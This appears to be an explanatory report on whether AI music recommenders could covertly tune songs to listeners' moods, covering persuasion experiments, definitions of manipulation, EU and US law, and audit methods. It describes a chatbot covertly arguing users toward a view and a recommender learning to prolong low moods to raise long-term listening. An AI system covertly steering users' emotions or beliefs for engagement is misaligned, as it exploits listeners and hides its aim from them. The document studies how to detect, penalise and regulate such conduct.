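A more recent experiment tested covert influence over a longer period, though on opinions instead of feelings. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

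After eight weeks, the covert group's opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, or about 1 percentage point of support for a specific proposal, with a margin of error that includes zero. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Covert persuasion had few opportunities, since the chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4 per cent of conversations and 40 per cent of the covert group never encountered it. But even among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only about 0.07 standard deviations, so a passing remark is probably much less convincing than a full discussion.

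Users of the modified chatbot were slightly more likely than users of the unmodified one to think their chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

We can't use these results to predict how music affects mood, because they measure changes in opinion. People can remember a good argument and use it again the next time the subject comes up, but they can't keep a good mood by remembering why they had it, and moods change through the day with sleep, work and company. In a side test, Velez and colleagues asked people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later, whereas the happiness in the lottery experiment had gone in about ten minutes.

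Music would also have some advantages over a chatbot. A streaming service could adjust every song it plays, while a chatbot can only influence someone when a suitable subject comes up. Slightly calmer or more exciting music also contains no biased sentence for a listener to object to. And participants in the chatbot experiment were told that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, a warning that ordinary streaming customers would not get.

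The experiment's effect was roughly ten times smaller when the influence had to fit into ordinary use than when researchers set up a persuasive conversation. Experiments on music usually have volunteers sit still and listen to a chosen piece, so their effects may also shrink outside the laboratory, when people listen while cooking or answering email.

### What a tiny effect means for 100 million people

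An effect too small for any individual to notice might still matter across a large audience. Kramer and colleagues made this argument about Facebook, calculating that even their smallest effect would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. The same reasoning can apply to a music service with 100 million listeners.

A mood can be called "very low" if it is more than two standard deviations below average. If moods follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, about 2.275 per cent of listeners, or 2,275,000 people, start below this cut-off. If the service lowered everyone's mood by 0.02 standard deviations, the size of the largest effects in the Facebook experiment, the cut-off would be only 1.98 standard deviations below the new average, and 2.385 per cent of listeners would be below it. That is an increase of 0.11 percentage points, or about 110,000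 people.

This number is less alarming than it sounds. All 110,000 people were already within 0.02 standard deviations of the cut-off, so none of them feels noticeably different from before. The calculation counts how many people cross the cut-off but doesn't measure whether crossing it harms them. The cut-off of two standard deviations is also arbitrary and doesn't correspond to a diagnosis of depression.

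The result depends heavily on how the effect is distributed as well. The table shows how it changes with different assumptions, keeping the same bell curve and cut-off:

| Assumption | Change in the number of people with a very low mood |
|---|---|
| Everyone's mood falls by 0.02 standard deviations | +110,000 |
| A random 2% of people fall by 1 standard deviation and the rest are unaffected | +272,000 |
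| The effect builds up until everyone has fallen by 0.2 standard deviations | +1,318,000 |
| Everyone's mood rises by 0.02 standard deviations | −106,000 |

In the second row, the average change is still 0.02, but it comes from a few people whose moods change enough that they would certainly notice. If these people were already unusually vulnerable, the number could be higher still, and if they were all in excellent moods, it could be close to zero. Knowing the average effect isn't enough to tell which of these cases applies.

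The third row depends on small effects adding up over weeks, and there is no good evidence that they do. Mood seems to recover quickly after music, and weekly surveys in the chatbot experiment showed no clear sign that covert persuasion grew stronger over time. People might also get used to the music or turn it off.

The most doubtful assumption is the 0.02. It comes from the words people wrote on Facebook. No study has measured the equivalent figure for covertly tuned music, and it could be larger, smaller or zero. Detecting an effect of this size would also take a very large sample, so small experiments that find nothing can't rule it out. Even if the figure were right, the calculation describes a single moment. If the effect fades within minutes, most of the extra 110,000 people with a very low mood would be back above the cut-off soon after the music stopped.

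## When does tuning music to feelings become manipulation, and is it banned?

Whether tuning music to people's feelings counts as manipulation depends on the definition, and the main definitions differ on whether the influence has to be secret, deliberate or harmful. The EU's ban on manipulative AI is narrower than most of these definitions because it requires significant harm, and nobody has shown that tuned music causes such harm. Consumer law comes closer to covering such tuning, but the EU rules that fit best were still a proposal in December 2026.

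### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as deliberate, hidden influence on someone's decisions that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Persuasion gives people reasons to weigh, and coercion leaves them one acceptable option, but in both cases they know what is happening. People who are being manipulated don't know, so they can't allow for the influence or resist it. The paper says online manipulation can cost people money, but it sees the deepest harm as a loss of autonomy, or control over one's own choices. On this view, people can be manipulated even into doing something that is good for them.

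This account doesn't fit music well because music mostly changes feelings, and someone who feels a little sadder after a playlist hasn't necessarily decided anything. Other definitions include feelings. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on chatbots, counts an AI system as manipulative if it covertly steers a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from that user.

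Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, wanted to describe manipulation by systems that nobody designed to manipulate. They identify four marks that a definition might use:

- **Incentive:** the system gets more reward in training if it changes people.
- **Intent:** the system acts as if it were planning the change, rather than causing it by chance. This doesn't imply that it has a mind.
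- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** people end up worse off than they would have been otherwise.

Intent and harm are especially hard to establish for music. Under one test of intent that Carroll and colleagues discuss, a system can intend only results it can observe. A recommender that records only listening time and skips can't observe moods, so by this test it could prolong someone's sadness without intending to.

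Whether the music did harm depends on what we compare the outcome with. If someone is sad at six o'clock and still sad at ten, but would have felt better by eight without the music, we would find no harm by comparing their mood at ten with their mood at six. Carroll and colleagues describe attempts to compare people with how they would have changed anyway, which is a better standard but much harder to measure.

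### How a recommender can gain from changing its listeners

Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender may benefit from changing what people like so that they become more predictable, because predictable people are easier to keep engaged. So a music service could gain by teaching its listeners to like a narrow range of songs, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

The same can happen with moods. Suppose people listen for 60 minutes on evenings when they feel low and 40 minutes on other evenings. A recommender has to choose between cheerful and gloomy songs for someone who feels low tonight:

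| | Minutes tonight | Chance of a low mood tomorrow | Expected minutes tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful songs | 60 | 20% | 44 | 104 |
| Gloomy songs | 57 | 50% | 50 | 107 |

A recommender that maximises tonight's listening will play the cheerful songs, but one that maximises listening over both evenings will play the gloomy ones. The second recommender needs no data about moods, because it only has to learn that people who hear certain songs tonight tend to listen more tomorrow.

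Carroll and colleagues would say that this system has an incentive to affect mood because its choice of songs affects the listener's mood, which in turn affects the system's reward. They also note that longer time horizons give a system more opportunities to manipulate. Spotify's podcast recommender has a long horizon because it estimates listening over two months, but there is no evidence that it affects anyone's mood.

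A system may also fail to act on an incentive, for example because it has too little data. The numbers in the table are invented. They depend on tonight's music affecting tomorrow's mood, but in most of the experiments people's feelings faded within minutes.

Developers can prevent a system from learning this strategy by training it on a model in which songs don't change the listener. Spotify's researchers trained their playlist program on such a model, but they did so because it made training easier.

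Another approach is to penalise unwanted changes in preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a way to predict, before release, how a recommender would change people's preferences. Developers can then penalise the recommender if the predicted changes depart from a set of "safe shifts". In simulations, penalised recommenders stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts. This would be harder to check with real people, because nobody can observe their preferences directly.

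In the example, suppose 30 per cent of people would still feel low tomorrow without any recommendations. With a penalty of half a minute for every percentage point above that, the gloomy songs lose 10 minutes and the cheerful ones score higher, at 104 minutes to 97. But someone has to decide which changes are unwanted. A penalty for every departure from 30 per cent would also discourage the system from cheering people up.

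### Five cases

The accounts are easier to compare on particular cases. In this table, "gain" extends the idea of an incentive to people, since a composer or shop owner can also benefit from changing how someone feels:

| Case | Gain from changing the listener | Deliberate | Hidden aim | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film score | Yes | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| Sleep playlist the listener asked for | Yes | Yes | No | Unlikely |
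| Shop music | Yes | Yes | Partly | Usually small |
| Generator tuned for listening time | Possibly | Unclear | Partly | Unclear |
| Feed that lengthens low moods because they raise use | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

A film audience may not notice that the composer has delayed a cadence, but they know the film is meant to frighten them. A listener who plays the sleep playlist has set the goal themselves. If the service fills it with cheaper recordings without saying so, it may be hiding a way it saves money, but the music still does what the listener asked for.

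Shop music is harder to classify. Most shoppers could guess that the owner wants the music to help sell things, but they didn't come to hear it and may not notice its effect as they decide what to buy. Someone who thinks manipulation requires secrecy could reasonably call this either manipulation or ordinary atmosphere.

It matters why people listen to the generator's music for longer. If the songs are better, the generator isn't exploiting any weakness. The case for calling it manipulative is much stronger if it has learned to avoid satisfying endings because people find it hard to stop in the middle of something. The same objective could produce either outcome.

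The low-mood feed is the clearest case of manipulation, but definitions differ even here. If nobody at the company knows what the feed is doing, no person is deliberately influencing listeners. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. A company that noticed the pattern and left it alone would meet that standard. Baron's standard seems more suitable for automated systems, because requiring deliberate influence would let a company avoid blame by not checking what its feed does.

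### If all music works on feelings, what is wrong with tuning it?

One objection to these accounts is that they would count most music as manipulation, which would make them too broad to be useful. Composers have long used techniques that listeners don't notice, and people listen because they want to be moved. Many deliberately choose sad songs. Kenton and others acknowledge that their definition, which Carroll and colleagues mention, might wrongly treat a story that plays on people's emotions as harmful.

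A hidden technique is arguably acceptable if listeners know about or would accept its aim. People who learn how a diverted cadence works can usually still enjoy it, but they would probably feel used if they learned that a service played them gloomy songs because sad customers listen longer. They may enjoy the music equally in both cases, so enjoyment alone doesn't show whether the technique is acceptable.

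This reply doesn't resolve every case. Pop producers want to move people and make money, and most listeners know that. A service could disclose its aim in vague terms, such as "we personalise music to keep you listening", and continue as before. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts that more covert influence is usually more manipulative, but warns that relying on covertness can backfire.

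Some philosophers therefore think manipulation can be open, and define it as careless influence instead. On that view, a music generator tuned only to maximize listening time would be suspect even if the company were honest about it, because its objective doesn't depend on whether the listening does people any good.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission adopted guidelines on how it interprets the Act's prohibitions, but they are non-binding, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025) breaks the ban into conditions, which amount to the following:

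1. An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This is reasonably likely to cause someone significant harm.

All the conditions must be met, as Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* emphasises.

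Ordinary music isn't subliminal in the usual sense, because people can hear it. But the Act's preamble also mentions techniques that impair people's choices without their awareness, which could include music tuned to unconscious predictions. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that, under the guidelines, brain-computer interfaces increase the risk of subliminal manipulation. A covert version of the Japanese playlist system, which used brain signals to select songs, might therefore attract more scrutiny than an ordinary streaming app.

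To prove distorted behaviour, a regulator would have to show that the music led people to do something, such as stay up half the night or buy a subscription, because a change of mood alone is not a decision. Playing one more song is a decision, but it is hard to argue that a song has appreciably impaired someone's ability to stop listening.

**Significant harm** can be physical, psychological or financial. Sadness that fades in two minutes would hardly qualify, but worsening depression might. It is less clear whether tiny effects on millions of people could add up to significant harm to a group. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Parliament wanted the ban to cover groups to prevent discriminatory effects, which is a different concern.

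Lawyers disagree about whether the ban requires intent. Privacy World reads the guidelines as covering purposefully manipulative techniques only if the company intends to cause significant harm. DLA Piper says human intent to deceive is not required, and the Future of Privacy Forum says it is enough if the effect is to distort behaviour. The view that intent is not required fits the Act better, since the wording quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* refers to "the objective, or the effect". The ban could therefore apply to a feed that learned by itself to prolong low moods, if a regulator could prove the other conditions.

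The Act also forbids AI systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. A low mood isn't on that list, though a depressive illness might count as a disability. This ban, too, applies only when the harm is significant.

### The Digital Services Act and addictive design

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from deceiving or manipulating people through the design of their interfaces. It would apply more naturally to a misleading autoplay button than to a song. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that Article 25 also doesn't cover practices that fall under EU consumer or data-protection law. A service that streams only licensed recordings may not count as an online platform under the Digital Services Act, which defines platforms as services that publish material on their users' behalf.

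The Commission has instead pursued addictive design mainly as a "systemic risk" under Articles 34 and 35, according to Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design*. These articles require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create.

In February 2026 the Commission announced its preliminary finding, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender could harm people's physical and mental wellbeing. In July it reached a similar preliminary finding about Meta, in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026).

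Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny* says the changes the Commission wants would require TikTok to redesign core features instead of relying on optional controls. The Commission asked Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and base its recommendations less on engagement, according to Euronews' *Instagram and Facebook hook users with addictive design, Commission finds* (2026). If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine Meta up to 6 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

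The request about recommendations is the most relevant to music because it concerns what the recommender optimises, not just how the screen looks. A very large music platform could face the same request if its recommender posed a comparable risk. But the findings are preliminary and concern video and social feeds, and regulators would need evidence that music recommendations harm people's wellbeing.

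### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The DSA Observatory (2026) argues that rules about individual decisions can't adequately deal with designs that shape people's behaviour and goals over time. Tuned music would be a good example, since no single song needs to have much effect.

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which is still in force. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had not yet taken positions when EU Internet Law & Policy Blog described the proposal. Its rules would start to apply 12 months after it became law.

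The proposal and the KIDS Act, another recent proposal, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). Article 10 would prohibit all businesses, not only platforms, from manipulating consumers through an online interface. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that another article would make clear that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". Regulators could then treat an extra hour of listening as such a decision, even if the customer bought nothing.

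Article 17 would require services to let people turn off features designed to encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and engagement streaks, according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026). The rule would also cover features that companies could reasonably foresee having that effect, which matters for systems that learn such strategies by themselves. But an off switch works best for features people can see, such as autoplay. A music generator's training isn't a separate feature, and listeners who don't know about it won't look for a switch.

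Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, criticises the proposal for leaving too much to users. The Commission considered turning off attention-maximising features by default, but rejected the idea partly because it could disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal advises the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), whose *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) had proposed presuming that addictive design is unfair if it uses emotional profiling. That would cover a feed that inferred people's moods, but it could miss the recommender in the example above, which learned only from listening minutes.

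The think tank ITIF (2026) makes the opposite criticism. It says there is no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that "compulsive" or "excessive" use could describe any engaging medium, from books to television. An album that someone plays all weekend could seem to fit too. The risk of covering ordinary listening is smaller if regulators target only features like autoplay and streaks, but a narrower rule is also less likely to reach the tuning of the music itself.

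The proposal also recognises that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, but only if they are "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Grief might qualify, but an ordinary bad evening probably wouldn't, even though that is when a low-mood feed would have most of its effect.

### United States law

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The commission's 1980 policy statement on unfairness says that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, which would help a case about tuned music. But it says that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Deception would be easier to prove if a service advertised a playlist as a way to lift people's moods but used it to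 keep them low.

People have also sued over addictive design under product-liability and negligence law. In November 2023 a federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, let young people proceed with claims against several social media companies over problems such as inadequate parental controls. She ruled that Section 230, a law that protects platforms when they publish other people's material, barred claims about engagement-driven algorithms. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood.

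A company that recommends other people's songs might get the same protection under Section 230. A company whose AI generates the songs would have a weaker claim to that protection, but could argue that music is speech protected by the First Amendment. Anyone suing either company for negligence would have to show that the music injured them.

### Which cases would the laws reach?

No court or regulator appears to have applied these laws to music tuned for mood. The likely results, from the wording of the rules and the cases so far, are:

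| Case | EU AI Act | Digital Services Act | Proposed Digital Fairness Act | US law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film score | No | No | No | No |
| Requested sleep playlist | No | No | Only features such as autoplay | Only if the service makes false claims |
| Shop music | No | No | Only if it seriously distorts purchases | Unlikely |
| Generator tuned for listening time | Unlikely | Only on a very large platform, if it creates a serious risk | Possibly | Unlikely |
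| Feed that lengthens low moods | Only with significant harm | Probably, on a very large platform | Probably | Possibly |

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would cover shop music because, despite its name, it would also apply to offline commercial practices. The AI Act would be relevant only if an AI system chose or generated the music. The existing EU directive on unfair commercial practices might already forbid the low-mood feed, but a regulator would first have to discover that the feed was prolonging people's low moods.

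## How could an auditor detect emotional tuning of music?

An auditor could probably find out whether a service plays gloomier, louder or more surprising music to some listeners than to others. It is much harder to show that the service does this to affect their feelings, because a recommender that only matches people's taste would produce many of the same playlists. There are five main ways to run such an audit:

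| Audit | What it needs | What it could show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring played tracks against the catalogue | Recordings and a surprise model | Whether the service favours more or less surprising music | The scores or the comparison tracks are poor |
| Test accounts | Automated accounts that imitate listeners | Whether signs of mood change what the service plays | The service detects or ignores the accounts |
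| Shared listening histories | Volunteers and their data | What real people hear, and how they feel at the time | People's own choices explain the pattern |
| Experiments on the listener's side | Volunteers who let software alter their music | Whether a change in the music changes mood | There are too few volunteers to find a small effect |
| Inspection inside the company | Objectives, experiment logs and training rewards | What the company optimised and what it knew | The company controls what the auditor sees |

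Nobody appears to have published an audit of a music service for emotional tuning. The closest precedents are audits of popularity in music and of emotion on social media.

### Scoring what the service plays

The simplest audit compares the tracks a service plays with similar tracks it could have played. For each played track, the auditor draws several others of the same genre, age and popularity from the catalogue, computes how surprising each track is, and checks whether the played tracks are more or less surprising on average. Bjare and colleagues have released free code that can compute surprise and uncertainty for an auditor's own recordings. According to *Open-Source Intelligence and Music Information Retrieval for Geographic Attribution of Musical Affect* (2026), the major streaming services no longer give new apps their ready-made emotion scores, so the auditor needs the recordings.

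The auditor should match the tracks on popularity. *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (2025) tested two recommendation algorithms on data from the music site Last.fm and found that both tended to favour popular artists. Miles and colleagues' chart comparison suggests that hit songs may also have more surprising chords. If so, a recommender that favoured hits would seem to favour surprise, even if nobody had tuned it to.

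But an auditor can also match too closely. If a service calms people by playing slower songs, and the auditor compares each song only with others of the same tempo, the difference disappears. A better audit would run the comparison twice, first matching songs on genre, age and popularity, then also on tempo and loudness. A gap that appears only in the first comparison would suggest that the service favours a certain tempo or loudness, while a gap that remains in the second would be better evidence that surprise itself matters.

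The surprise scores are a further weakness. Bjare and colleagues' models agree only moderately with IDyOM, and the agreement varies by instrument. When the researchers pooled the same folk tunes played on five synthesised instruments, the correlation for their earlier model was 0.39, lower than for four of the five instruments separately. Two playlists with equally surprising melodies could therefore get different scores because they use different instruments. Even a perfect score would describe only the music, so this audit can't show that anyone's mood changed.

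### Test accounts in different moods

Automated accounts, often called sock puppets, let an auditor control what a streaming service learns about a listener. For *Exploring Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation Models and Commercial Steaming Services* (2022), researchers created twelve accounts on each of Spotify, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. Each account followed a real listener's top ten artists. The researchers also considered Apple Music and Pandora, but could not build profiles there from a chosen set of artists.

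To study mood, an auditor could create pairs of accounts and give both accounts in each pair the same favourite artists for several weeks. The auditor would then toss a coin to choose which account starts to act sad, for instance by opening breakup playlists late at night. If the two accounts begin to get different music, the sad behaviour is the likely cause. The auditor should also record the position of each recommendation, because a service could promote a gloomy playlist without adding anything new. Holtz and colleagues describe how Spotify's home screen ranks both its rows and the items within each row.

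Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, point out that auditors can use sock puppets without the platform's cooperation. However, most platforms forbid them, some recommenders might detect them and behave differently, and even a well-trained sock puppet acts only as its designer assumes a person would.

Audit results can also go out of date. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), researchers spent about nine person-months trying to reproduce earlier TikTok audits and found that the recommender had changed significantly in three years. Watch time now had the strongest influence on what an account saw next. Following other accounts didn't seem to work on TikTok's website, even for real users, so an auditor who tested only follows could have wrongly concluded that TikTok didn't personalise its feed.

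A sock puppet has no feelings, so these tests can show that a service reacts to signs of sadness but not whether the reaction makes a sad person feel better or worse.

### Listening histories from real people

Volunteers can supply the mood data an auditor lacks. For *The BEATS Dataset* (2026), researchers retrieved participants' Spotify playback records every 30 seconds, which showed what device they used and whether they heard each track in full. The researchers also gave them questionnaires on mood, stress and symptoms of depression at the beginning and end of the study. An auditor would also need short mood ratings before and after individual listening sessions, since most effects of music seem to fade within minutes.

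Not everyone wants to share such data. The study in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022) collected logs through ListenBrainz, a site that records what its users play. The paper warns that privacy concerns may make people reluctant to link ListenBrainz to Spotify. The people who agree to share their data may differ from other customers.

In the EU, people can also ask a company for their own data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) examined how major online services handled such requests in 2018 and 2023. The process was satisfactory for nearly all the services, but the amount of data they returned varied greatly. An auditor who combined files from several services might mistake missing data from one company for a difference in its behaviour.

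A listening history usually doesn't list the tracks the service considered and rejected, and it mixes the service's choices with the listener's. The auditor can partly separate the two by comparing the songs a person picked with the songs autoplay added the same evening. If the autoplay songs are much gloomier than the person's own choices, the difference deserves a closer look, but it isn't yet evidence of emotional tuning.

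### Why taste-matching leaves the same traces

People's listening has a consistent mood even when nobody is trying to influence them. For *Mood Classification Using Listening Data* (2020), researchers attached mood labels to about nine million plays by a million listeners. On average, 65.4 per cent of a person's plays carried their most common mood label. This is partly because one track can have several labels, some of which may be common among all listeners. Still, a recommender that learns from such histories will tend to play sad songs to people who already play them.

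An auditor who sees only a playlist may be unable to tell why a recommender chose it. Three recommenders might give the same melancholy folk playlist to a woman who likes the genre and has had a bad day. One chooses it because listeners with similar histories finish those songs, another because she has just played three quiet songs in a row, and the third because it has learned that gloomy evenings lead to more listening the next day.

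Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) faced this problem on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. An algorithm that ranks posts by expected engagement might pick emotional tweets because it exploits people's impulses, or because people like emotional tweets. Comparing its choices with a chronological feed can't distinguish these explanations, since people may want more emotion than the accounts they follow provide. The researchers therefore also asked people what they wanted to see.

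In February 2023, researchers used a browser extension to collect the top ten tweets from each of 806 people's ranked feeds, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants rated both sets in a random order. According to the 2025 journal version, the ranked tweets made readers angrier than the recent ones did, by 0.27 standard deviations. They also made readers slightly more anxious (0.12), happier (0.12) and sadder (0.09).

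People only slightly preferred the tweets in Twitter's ranked feed to recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), and among political tweets they preferred the recent ones (by 0.18). But Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. The ranking apparently increased use without making people much more satisfied, and an auditor would look for the same pattern in music.

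When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by what readers said they wanted, the selection made them happier and less angry, sad and anxious. But there were only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so the result may not apply to a platform that chooses from millions. What people say they want is also an imperfect guide, since a listener might ask for jazz to improve their taste and then be glad to hear pop.

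### Two tests that could tell them apart

An auditor could test whether the music changes when a listener's apparent mood changes but their taste stays the same. The signs of mood should reveal as little as possible about musical taste. Following a podcast about grief, or entering a low mood in an app that asks for one, would be better than skipping cheerful songs, because any taste-matching system should respond to the skips by playing fewer of those songs.

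However, a service that responds to mood can be helpful, as when it plays soothing music to someone who is upset. The other test is therefore whether the service favours listening time over the listener's stated goal. Before each session, volunteers would say what they wanted from the music, such as to calm down, concentrate or have a good cry. Afterwards they would rate how well each track had helped. The most informative tracks are those that people listen to for a long time but rate as unhelpful.

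Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, made a similar comparison for 715 American users of X. They asked people about their values and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values (average rank correlation 0.30), but the values that the algorithm promoted correlated negatively with people's own (−0.15). In a replication, the latter correlation was slightly positive for Republicans and still negative for Democrats.

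The researchers suspect that people reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm learns from those replies to show them more such posts. They haven't tested this explanation directly. A music service could similarly misread people who leave a playlist on because they have stopped paying attention.

An auditor could combine the two tests. Suppose volunteers say they want to cheer up, and the auditor counts how many of the next tracks are gloomy:

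| Who chose the music | Ordinary evening | Low evening | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent taste-matching program | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Streaming service | 22% | 40% | 18 points |

The auditor trains the independent program only on what the volunteers have played, so its 10-point increase estimates the increase that ordinary matching would produce on a low evening. The service's increase is 8 points larger. The difference could still be harmless, because the service has far more data, which may show that these songs help people who feel low. If volunteers rate the extra songs as unhelpful but listen to them for longer, emotional tuning to increase listening time becomes a much better explanation.

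This would not show that anyone at the company intended it. The test also depends on the quality of the independent program, because a bad one would leave a large gap that the auditor could misread. The auditor should try several programs and report how much the gap varies between them.

### Changing the music and measuring the mood

An auditor has to change a recommender's choices at random to learn whether those choices affect feelings. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X without the company's help in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). Volunteers installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed, used a language model to score the political posts, and rearranged the feed before it appeared on screen.

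The experiment lasted ten days. For the first three, the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, some people saw fewer posts expressing hostility to political opponents or antidemocratic attitudes, some saw more, and control groups saw their usual feeds. Short surveys within the feed asked people how they felt on a scale from 0 to 100. These were the changes relative to the control groups, among the 1,256 people who completed the study:

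| | Anger | Sadness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | −5.1 | −3.7 |
| More hostile posts | +5.1 | +4.4 |

Feelings of calm and excitement did not change significantly, and the survey after the experiment showed no detectable effect on emotions. When asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74 per cent of participants said they hadn't noticed any impact. This is good evidence that a feed can briefly change people's feelings without most of them noticing, although the participants had all agreed to take part in a study.

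Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. An auditor who looked only at engagement could have missed the change in emotion. The result is also evidence against the idea that making people angrier reliably keeps them on the platform, though a larger study might find a small effect.

Volunteers could install a player app that sometimes replaces a music service's next track with a similar but less surprising one, and asks about their mood before and after. This would test how surprise affects mood, but not whether the service is influencing it. To audit the service itself, the app could randomly switch between the service's personalised order and a shuffled version of the same tracks. Any average difference in mood would come from the personalised order. Both tests depend on the service letting outside apps control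 playback, and it could withdraw that permission.

### How many listeners an experiment needs

The smaller an effect is, the more people it takes to distinguish it from chance. For two equal groups, the usual formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of size *d* if it exists.

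| Difference in mood (standard deviations) | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 780 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 12,560 |
| 0.02 | 39,000 | 78,000 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. The effect in the last row is about the size of the largest effects in Facebook's emotional contagion experiment. If covert tuning changed mood by 0.02 standard deviations, a university team that recruited 1,200 people would get a significant result only about 6 per cent of the time, hardly more often than if there were no effect. If such a study finds nothing, it can rule out a large effect on the average listener, but it is almost no evidence against a tiny one.

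A company with 100 million listeners could reach the sample size in the last row with fewer than one in a thousand of them. It would still have to ask people how they felt, and if one in 20 answered, it would need to ask about 1.6 million, fewer than the 2 million in Spotify's week-long playlist test.

Outsiders can do better by testing each volunteer many times. Suppose half the variation in mood ratings comes from lasting differences between people and half from changes between sessions. If each person hears 20 personalised sessions and 20 shuffled ones in random order, comparing each person's ratings for the two kinds of session removes the lasting differences. About 980 people would then be enough to detect an effect of 0.02, fewer than Piccardi and colleagues recruited.

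This figure is optimistic because it assumes that the effect is the same for everyone and that the sessions are independent, but two sessions on the same bad day are likely to have similar ratings. The design would also miss any effect that builds up over weeks, because everyone keeps switching between the two versions. Detecting slow effects requires separate groups, and therefore the larger numbers in the table.

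By the same formula, small studies with test accounts are also likely to detect only large differences. If an auditor divided twelve accounts into two groups of six, the groups' averages would have to differ by more than one and a half standard deviations for the test to be likely to detect the difference. Collecting more songs from each account helps less than it might seem, because songs chosen for the same account resemble one another.

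### Inspecting the company's records

An inside auditor could look directly at what a recommender's training rewards. The most useful records would show the reward formula, how far ahead the system counts future listening, any mood estimates it receives, and the results of past experiments.

*MeloTune* (2026) describes a music app that predicts how the listener's mood will develop and chooses songs accordingly. When users opt in to research, the app logs every play and skip, the predicted path of their mood, the action it chose and the reasoning behind it. With logs like these, an auditor could replay a decision with a different predicted mood and see whether the song changed.

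A recommender rewarded for future listening could learn to prolong low moods without ever estimating mood, so an auditor can't rely on searching the code for mood-related terms. The auditor could also retrain the system with a reward that counts only the current session. If the retrained system no longer played extra gloomy songs, that would be good evidence that the original played them for their effect on later listening. This test requires access to the company's models and data.

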